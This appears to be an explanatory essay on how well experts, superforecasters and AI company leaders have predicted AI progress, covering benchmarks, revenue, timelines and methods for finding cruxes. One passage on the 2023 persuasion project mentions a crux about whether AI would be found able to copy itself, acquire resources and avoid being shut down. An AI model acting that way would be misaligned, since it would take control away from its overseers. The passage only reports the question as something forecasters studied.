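Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the academic paper on the tournament, that four months of debate didn't change either side's views much, even though both had incentives to share their best arguments. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no outcome will soon prove them wrong. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The institute later found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

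### Do forecasters learn from their mistakes?

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores from AI experts and superforecasters between 2021 and 2023. Both groups underestimated progress, and the results on benchmarks such as MATH fell far into the upper tail of their forecast distributions. In the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated but superforecasters' predictions were still too low, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

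A survey for 2025 suggests that people who follow AI closely can learn to predict benchmarks fairly well. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people where things would stand at the end of that year. Most had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. They expected rapid progress, and half thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

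| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
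| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These benchmark forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from 2022. However, they covered only a year, and the FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the start of the survey, so many respondents only had to predict the rest of the rise.

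The biggest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the log-odds rose nearly twice as much as the median forecaster expected. Some respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Others pointed to the difficulty of the tasks without looking at the trend.

Flaws in the benchmark may explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this because earlier analyses estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were flawed. But OpenAI's audit soon afterwards implied that at least 16% were, which could have made a score of 88% impossible even for a perfect programmer.

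Respondents had more trouble predicting the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. Their median forecasts were a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy level would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. On weapons, many people correctly doubted that models would invent new threats but underestimated how much the models could help novices.

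Revenue was the most striking miss. The survey's starting figure was out of date, as the companies' real annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But the correct figure would not have fixed many of the forecasts, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year and it grew 4.8-fold. Even people with unusually high expectations of the technology underestimated how quickly customers would pay for it.

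Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 and people who expected it later, though those with later dates did slightly better.

### The institute's later panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Benjamin Todd, who has written widely on AI timelines, joined the panel in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. The coding forecast in the table comes from the institute's own account.

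| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Most panelists below Todd's 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | About 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

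All five forecasts were too low. The forecast for work tasks was the closest, and those for difficult mathematics and programming were the furthest off. Todd puts the best FrontierMath score at 40% at the end of 2025, already above most panelists' forecasts for 2026.

Sources give different best scores for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of very hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a best score of 33%, which GPT-5.2 reached soon after that round of the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025. A reader's comment on the institute's post says the set had only 15 problems, in which case 33% means five solved and 53% means eight. The gap could come from a different model or from one of the new problem sets that the benchmark adds over time.

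Both figures were far above the median expert forecast of 14% for 2026, which did not reach 33% until the end of 2030. The commenter notes that before GPT-5.2, the best four models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems that AI as a whole could solve. On a test this short, each extra problem adds nearly seven percentage points.

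In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they did nine months earlier. Their newer forecasts may therefore be less biased than the ones in the table, but hardly any have come due.

### The miss on mathematics

AI researchers may have made the largest error in December 2024, in the AI Impacts survey published in September 2026. They were asked when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released what it said was a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow.

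If the solution is right, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. A median leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date, so an early solution wouldn't prove it wrong, but one this early would still have been a big surprise. For example, someone with a median of 2054 who thought the chance was the same every year would have put the probability of a solution by September 2026 at about 4%.

Mathematicians haven't finished checking OpenAI's proof. The company published it with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a correct solution, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different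 proofs. In late October, the company announced a second Millennium result, on Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists look at it.

The evidence that the survey forecast was wrong doesn't depend entirely on those two proofs, because the survey question covered major open problems more generally. Todd says AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October. Many of those solutions also need checking, and mathematicians could argue about which of the problems are as hard as a Millennium problem, but the survey's forecast of 2054 already looks very late.

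Other groups were closer, though they answered different questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Helping is much easier than solving one outright. Todd gave only a 7% chance by December 2027. He had assumed a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas.

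### Company leaders, scenario writers and sceptics

Heads of AI companies make many predictions, but they rarely attach probabilities to them. The anonymous website behind AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known claims, five of which it had settled by September. It marks all three of the settled claims by company leaders as misses:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Google the share was still only half in 2026, but at Anthropic, where Claude wrote most of the merged code by August of that year, he may have been early by a year or less.
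- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This was a clear miss. GPT-5, from August of that year, scored only 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of cognitive tests.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. It is harder to judge because "join the workforce" could mean almost anything. Some developers in METR's second trial were already running several agents at once that year, but few people would have called the agents colleagues.

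The website picks the predictions that attract the most attention, which are probably bolder than average. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. This fits Amodei's claim about code if we look only at Anthropic, but it fits Musk's claim poorly, since a year later it is still hard to find anyone who thinks AI is smarter than every human at everything.

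*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it describes events month by month. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the world had taken 16 months to get about as far as the scenario did in 11 to 14, so it was two to five months behind. Several of them also wrote the scenario, so an outside check is useful. Todd points out that actual revenue was ahead of the scenario, whose leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was around $65 billion. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

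That judgment covers the scenario's early stages, in which AI gets better at coding and companies spend more on it. The dramatic events come later, and most of their dates haven't arrived.

Leopold Aschenbrenner has a similar record. In *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series, he expected superintelligence within about a decade. A forum post, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, finds that AI met his benchmark forecasts but that revenue was well behind his figure of about $100 billion a year. The most generous estimate from March 2026 was $60 billion. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion four months later, so the verdict on revenue depends on the date of the assessment and whether the companies' revenues should be added together. The post also gives Aschenbrenner no credit for predicting a shocking leap in quality, because most people hadn't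 experienced one.

Sceptics have made fewer testable claims. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of mathematical breakthrough that OpenAI announced 14 months later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of current AI, called this "pure fantasy". If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution holds up, Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong. One exchange is little evidence of either man's accuracy, and Schmidt has made other predictions that could turn out worse.

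Sceptics are also harder to prove wrong. If someone says AGI will arrive by 2027 and it doesn't, they will be visibly wrong in 2028. Someone who says it won't arrive before 2045 can be proved wrong earlier, but can't be proved right for almost twenty years. A list of failed predictions will therefore contain many optimists.

### How good is the evidence that everyone was too slow?

Todd concludes from his comparison that almost everyone, himself included, underestimated AI over the last 18 months, superforecasters and the public most of all. Three of his five formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave, and the other two were too low. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one.

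His comparison has some weaknesses, since he chose which questions to discuss and his own forecasts are among those he judges. To his credit, he reports his failures, but another writer might have picked questions on robotics or office work, where forecasters have tended to overestimate progress.

Underestimates also often come to light sooner than overestimates. Suppose one person forecasts $90 billion of revenue for the end of 2026 and another $225 billion. Once revenue reaches $100 billion in July, the $90 billion forecast looks too low, but nobody can say until December whether the $225 billion forecast was too high. Todd forecast $225 billion and thinks it may prove too optimistic. A tally in October, when many of the forecasts still have two months to run, will therefore overstate how common underestimates are relative to overestimates.

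The outcomes of these questions are also correlated. If AI models improve faster than expected, their scores in mathematics and coding will rise together, and customers will probably buy more of them. The five misses in the LEAP table are therefore closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones, so they are weaker evidence of a permanent bias than they seem.

In 2025, during much of the same period, the people who took AI Digest's survey were roughly right about most benchmarks, so "almost everyone" is also too strong.

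### Where forecasters expected too much

Self-driving cars are probably the best-known disappointment. In April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by about 2021, which AI Forecast Ledger also counts as a miss. Both men assumed that because AI was quickly learning one skill, such as recognising objects or reading scans, it would soon learn the rest of the job.

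Public concern about AI rose much less in 2025 than AI Digest's respondents expected. The least accurate forecasts came from respondents who thought AI's effects on jobs would make technology a major political issue within the year.

People who expected AI to have little effect on the economy have done better. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, thought AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it hasn't. This was easy to predict over 18 months, since large economies rarely change much that quickly.

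The common claim that forecasters underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its effects is only roughly true. Forecasters overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, as well as some developments in the physical world and the economy. But LEAP's panelists slightly underestimated how much people would use AI at work, and nearly everyone underestimated AI revenue.

### AI systems as forecasters

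Some of the best forecasters may soon be AI systems. In September 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, ahead of hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions, Hindustan Times reports. Developers can test these systems on past events by giving them only the information available at the time, then adjust the instructions and try again.

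These results cover many kinds of world events, mostly over a few months. They don't show that AI systems are good at predicting AI milestones. Superforecasters with excellent records on world events gave the Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

### The records side by side

The groups answered different questions over different periods, so the table can't rank them.

| Group | Number of questions | Result | Typical error |
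|---|---|---|---|
| Early predictions of human-level AI, reviewed by Armstrong and Sotala | 95 predictions | They differed by about a century | Failed ones were too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 survey | 32 | Brier score of 0.21 (0.19 in another copy) | Too slow on text and code, too fast on games and robotics |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 4 on AI, of 38 resolved | Gave 24.6% on average to what happened with AI | Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology |
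| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 4 on AI, of 38 resolved | Gave 9.7% on average to what happened with AI | Same, but further off on AI |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | 1 | Median of 2054 for a major open mathematics problem | About 28 years too late, if OpenAI's proof holds |
| AI Digest respondents, for 2025 | 10 settled | Close on most benchmarks | Revenue too low, public concern too high |
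| LEAP panel, forecasts in Todd's comparison and on coding | 5 | Outcomes exceeded all five | Too slow, most of all on mathematics and coding |
| Todd, on the same panel | 5, some not yet due | Three within his range | Two misses, both too slow |
| *AI 2027*, as graded in August 2026 | One scenario | 70–90% of the predicted pace | Slightly too fast overall, too low on revenue |
| Amodei, Musk and Altman, in AI Forecast Ledger | 3 | None judged true on time | Too early |

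## How far should past accuracy count for forecasts of AGI?

A good record of predicting benchmark scores should count for something in a discussion of AGI, but for less than it first appears. Forecasts about similar tests tend to be right or wrong together, so several correct ones are weaker evidence of skill than the same number of unrelated successes. Someone can also predict test scores well without knowing how long it will take AI to go from high scores to doing whole jobs.

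### Four successes or one?

In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Suppose for simplicity that each group had given its average to every outcome. Each outcome would then favour the experts by 24.6 to 9.7, or about 2.5 to 1. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 41 to 1. Someone who began with even odds on which group understood AI progress better would end up 98% sure that it was the experts.

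Now suppose all four outcomes depended on a single fast year for AI. The experts gave that year a 24.6% chance, the superforecasters gave it 9.7%, and both groups expected all four results to follow from it. After the first result, the other three add no evidence, so the ratio stays at 2.5 to 1 and the same person ends up only 72% sure.

If we replace the averages with the separate probabilities in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the four ratios range from 2.2 to 3.7 and multiply to about 65. If the speed of AI progress alone decided all four results, any speed high enough for the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, would have produced the other three as well. Only the Olympiad probabilities would then matter, and their ratio is 3.7 (8.6% against 2.3%). The true combined ratio is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65, because the same few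 language models produced most of the results.

### From test scores to AGI

Two forecasters might both expect AI to saturate every current benchmark by 2028. One thinks AI will be able to do nearly all office work two years later, and the other thinks it will take twenty. They will have identical records on benchmarks until 2028, and those records can't show who is right about the gap.

So far, accuracy about benchmarks and accuracy about economic effects have often not gone together. Many forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on employment or GDP. Naam thinks the best-known AI forecasts are badly wrong about real work, but he says their creators have in many cases been "stunningly accurate". Both of his claims could be true, because much of that accuracy concerns things that are easier to measure than office work.

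Even when forecasters have a good record in geopolitics, it can also be unclear which of their AGI forecasts to use. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) compares several answers from the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transforms the economy as much. Their median for a system that passes four specified tests was 2060. The later survey offered no reward for accuracy and used a different definition, but such a large difference suggests that their views on AGI were not very settled.

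The first real test of these forecasts comes in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't, which is hardly any evidence.

### Enthusiasts and lucky guessers

Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate in a period of rapid progress. In the tournament, the domain experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on carbon capture, which both groups overestimated and for which the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts may have been right about AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own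 field, and AI happened to progress rapidly.

One way to check for this is to see whether a forecaster has ever expected slow progress, as Daniel Kokotajlo once did. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his answers in 2018 implied a median of around 2070 for AGI. By November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass the point of no return by 2030. His colleague Eli Lifland still had a median of 2060 in 2021, partly because he assumed that people who go into AI are biased towards early dates. The assumption was sensible, but he now thinks 2060 was far too late.

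Luck is harder to rule out, because people usually notice forecasters after they have been right. Suppose 1,000 people answer ten independent yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. About one will get all ten right, and may become famous for it. If all ten answers instead depend on whether AI progress is fast that year, and each person guesses that with a single coin toss, about 500 will get all ten right. A fair comparison would include everyone who made forecasts at the time, as the tournament did.

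### What studies of long-range forecasting found

There is little direct evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead. *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found few lessons in past forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, the information needed to check others was missing, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

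*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts of up to 25 years. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, all the outcomes were known.

| Topic | Specialists' Brier score | Others' Brier score |
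|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The specialists did better on nuclear weapons than both the other participants and a rule that gave every country the average rate of change. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists had no advantage on borders. As forecasts reached further ahead, everyone's errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

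So knowing a subject can improve 25-year forecasts, at least in some fields. But the 1988 group had 13 people and the 1997 group had 34, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose topics where change is slow and its causes are fairly well known. They attribute whatever success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

AGI is a very different question because it has never happened and the technology behind it changes every few months. The closest comparison in the study is nuclear war. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have had the worse Brier score, 0.85 to 0.73. One event would have reversed the ranking, and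 the arrival of AGI would do the same to forecasters who rank well because they have correctly predicted every year that it won't arrive.

Even proven accuracy may not help us choose between forecasts of the distant future. The specialists and the others gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 years (40% and 42%). Knowing which group had been more accurate over 25 years therefore made almost no difference to the longer forecasts.

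### How much should insiders' views count?

People who work at AI companies see models that outsiders can't, and Anthropic's acceleration was much clearer once METR counted unreleased models. Zvi complains that company staff had long said their private information pointed to short timelines, and that people surprised by METR's report should have listened.

But insiders also gain when people believe their forecasts. Investors in Anthropic's planned share offering, for example, will pay more if they think its product will soon do most office work. The same belief helps companies raise money from private investors and recruit researchers. Even honest staff are a biased sample, because people who think AGI is many decades away are less likely to join a company trying to build it.

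Inside knowledge of the current pace also doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the date. Anthropic forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which Redwood Research had thought very unlikely. That forecast could still turn out to be right, but it now looks too early, because Anthropic's staff said in the autumn that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of training.

In its April 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to some AI company insiders' claims that automated AI research is coming soon, because if nobody at the companies thought full automation of coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that some researchers would predict full automation by 2029 if it were coming by then, and an 80% chance that some would predict it if it weren't. Hearing the prediction would favour the early date by only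 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while hearing no such prediction would favour a later date by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. These numbers are invented, but AI companies have thousands of researchers, so a few are likely to expect the milestone soon whether or not it is coming.

Claims that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. He was speaking for himself, and he wants companies to pause development until they have made much more progress on safety. A pause would cost OpenAI money, so a wish to promote the company doesn't explain his view. He could still be wrong for other reasons. Mother Jones describes the people who worry most about such disasters as a small world whose premises others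 dispute, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

The best way to use insiders' knowledge is to ask for their measurements and treat their predicted dates separately. Outside evaluators can help with this, but companies decide how much access they get, as Mother Jones points out. Anthropic, for example, says it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access.

### When a forecaster keeps changing the date

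Around the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. Some compared his old *most likely* year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. The table shows medians for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures are approximate, based on the group's statement that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

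| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: new model gave earlier dates |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*, and early results from another model |
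| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons, and better coding agents |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the group) | Same range | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. If Kokotajlo had known in early 2025 that his median would be later by the end of the year, he should have moved it straight away. His median then moved later several times in a row. Some of this movement happens automatically as time passes without AGI, but a long run of changes in one direction can also mean the forecaster is reacting too slowly. *Quickly, There's No Time* argues that people should have made many of the November revisions months earlier.

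Forecasters can also overreact to evidence. One test is to add up the squares of all the changes a forecaster makes to their probability on a yes-or-no question, including the last change to 0% or 100% when the question is settled. If they start at probability *p* and use the evidence well, this total should average *p* × (1 − *p*) over many questions, or 0.25 for questions that start at 50%. A forecaster whose totals average more than this is changing their forecasts too much.

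Kokotajlo's statements imply that in January 2025 he gave AI of this kind about a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and perhaps 15% a year later. In November 2026, his figure was within the group's range of 35% to 65%. The squared changes so far add up to between 0.16 and 0.37, and the final change, when the question is settled, will add at least 0.12. The total will therefore probably be above 0.25, the expected total for a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly on the evidence. But this is only one question, and the evidence may really have changed enough to justify the larger total.

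The reasons for each change are more informative. In April 2026, the group partly responded to new measurements of time horizons. But Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With horizons doubling every four months, that alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier. The change may have been right, but nobody outside the group could have predicted it or can easily check it.

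The grading of *AI 2027* raises a similar problem. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, or 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. Second Thoughts pointed out that their estimate of uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research, was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the higher overall figure. Nine months later, the group estimated that uplift was ahead of the scenario. AI's contribution may have grown very quickly in between, but such a large reversal also suggests that nobody can measure it well.

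The question also changed, because since August the forecasts have assumed no deliberate slowdown, which by itself gives earlier dates. The members also influence each other. In 2024, Lifland moved his median earlier, at least partly because he was spending time with people who had shorter timelines. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had chosen a slower growth rate for uplift partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. When two members revise in the same direction, they may be responding to the same argument.

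The November revision was a reasonable response to evidence that was very unlikely under the group's model. But the median moved more than three years later in 2025 and then about as far back in 2026, so it could easily move by three years again, and plans based on it should allow for that.

### Can AI systems do better?

AI systems, such as the winner of September's Metaculus Cup, are now competitive with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. They could be very useful for the parts of a timeline that resolve within months, such as the next benchmark scores or a company's revenue.

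Like human records, language models' short-range forecasting records don't establish their long-range accuracy. Long-range accuracy may be even harder to test in models, because recent training text includes the outcomes of Tetlock's questions from 1997. To test a model's 25-year forecasts fairly on history, developers would have to train it only on text from before the forecast period. A model trained on thousands of human opinions about AGI may also repeat the most common ones, so its agreement with human forecasters adds little evidence.

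One practical advantage of AI forecasters is that it's easier to test whether their answers depend on how a question is worded. A person will remember the date they just gave for AGI when they hear the question reworded, but a developer can put each version to a fresh copy of the same model. If the model's answers differ as much as the superforecasters' did in 2022, its success in the Metaculus Cup is no reason to trust any of its dates for AGI.

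## How can a discussion find out what a disagreement rests on?

People who disagree about AGI have to look at the disagreement itself, because a good forecasting record doesn't show who is right. The most helpful step is to find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one person's forecast.

Some disagreements can be settled without looking for a crux. The working paper *Why They Disagree*, which analyses debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises behind people's views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. If two people mean different things by "AGI", agreeing on a definition may be enough. If they disagree about what current models can do, they can test a model. Cruxes are most useful for causal disagreements, such as whether AI that codes well will soon run its own research, because nobody can look up the answer yet. Moral premises shouldn't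 affect a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### What a crux is worth

Suppose Ana gives a 60% chance that an automated AI researcher will exist by the end of 2029, and Ben gives 10%. They look for evidence that could change their estimates before then. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so Ana and Ben ask whether an independent study will find by mid-2027 that some leading company is improving its models three times as fast as before.

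| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a study finds a threefold pace | 50% | 10% |
| Forecast for the automated researcher if it does | 90% | 55% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 30% | 5% |
| Forecast now | 60% | 10% |

The fourth number in each column has to follow from the first three. Ana's does, since 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, and so does Ben's, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. If Ana had said 50% in the third row, her first three numbers would imply a forecast of 70% instead of 60%, and she would have to change one of the four.

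Ana and Ben are now 50 points apart. The gap will shrink to 35 points if a study finds a threefold pace and to 25 if none does.

Ana and Ben can also use these numbers to work out how much of their disagreement comes from each question. If Ben accepted Ana's 50% chance of a threefold pace but kept his other views, his forecast would rise from 10% to 30%. So 20 points of the gap come from what they expect a study to find, and the other 30 from what they think the result would mean. If Ana accepted Ben's chance instead, the split would be 24 and 26. Arguing about METR's methods could therefore settle less than half of their disagreement.

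A crux is worth more to a forecaster if it is likely to change their forecast by a lot. One way to measure this is with the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes a probability *p* expects a score of *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for Ana. Learning what the studies found would lower her expected score to 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.15, a drop of 0.09. Learning whether the automated researcher will arrive would lower it to zero, a drop of 0.24. The crux is therefore worth 0.09 / 0.24, or 38%, as much to her as knowing the answer. For Ben it is worth 25%.

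### Eight weeks of arguing about catastrophe

Real cruxes are usually much weaker than that one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and concerned the risk of catastrophe, not timelines. The main question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an almost permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

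The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. It worked like this:

1. Everyone forecast the chance of catastrophe.
2. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then proposed cruxes, mostly ones that would resolve by 2030.
3. The organisers turned the best of about 250 ideas into 33 questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each. They developed the most promising into four more detailed questions, which took about an hour each.
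4. For each question, participants gave the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small movement wasn't all due to the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

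One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, a reduction of about 5%. Learning the answer to Ana and Ben's question would narrow the gap between them by 40% or more.

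The institute uses a logarithmic measure of a crux's value, expressed as a percentage of the value of knowing the answer to the question in dispute. By this measure, Ana and Ben's crux would be worth 30% to Ana and 24% to Ben. Among the real participants, the median person's best question was worth about 5% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics.

Part of the reason is that someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to later put it at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. This is often less of a problem in timeline disagreements, since few people put the chance of AGI by 2040 as low as 0.1%.

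The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried group's best cruxes tended to concern alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' best cruxes tended to concern lethal technologies and AI that had visibly tried to gain power. Some popular topics were uninformative to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by more than 4% a year on average and whether governments would require companies to test models before release.

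Each group found it informative whether people they trusted would change their minds. The worried participants' median forecast was 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their views and 32% if those researchers didn't. This may be a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but we can't tell from this kind of crux what evidence would persuade those people.

The deeper difference between the two sides seems to have been about how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to other large animals once humans arrived. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, because each side could list the other's best arguments at the end.

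The most useful result for a discussion of timelines is one the groups agreed on. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If they had debated only whether powerful AI would arrive this century, they might have thought they agreed.

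### Finding better questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, looked for cruxes by interviewing people, rather than starting with questions already popular on forecasting sites, as is often done. They asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and which events would change that number substantially. Only events with at least a 10% chance of happening counted. Interviewees could also say what would matter next if one of those events occurred, which is why the method is called a tree.

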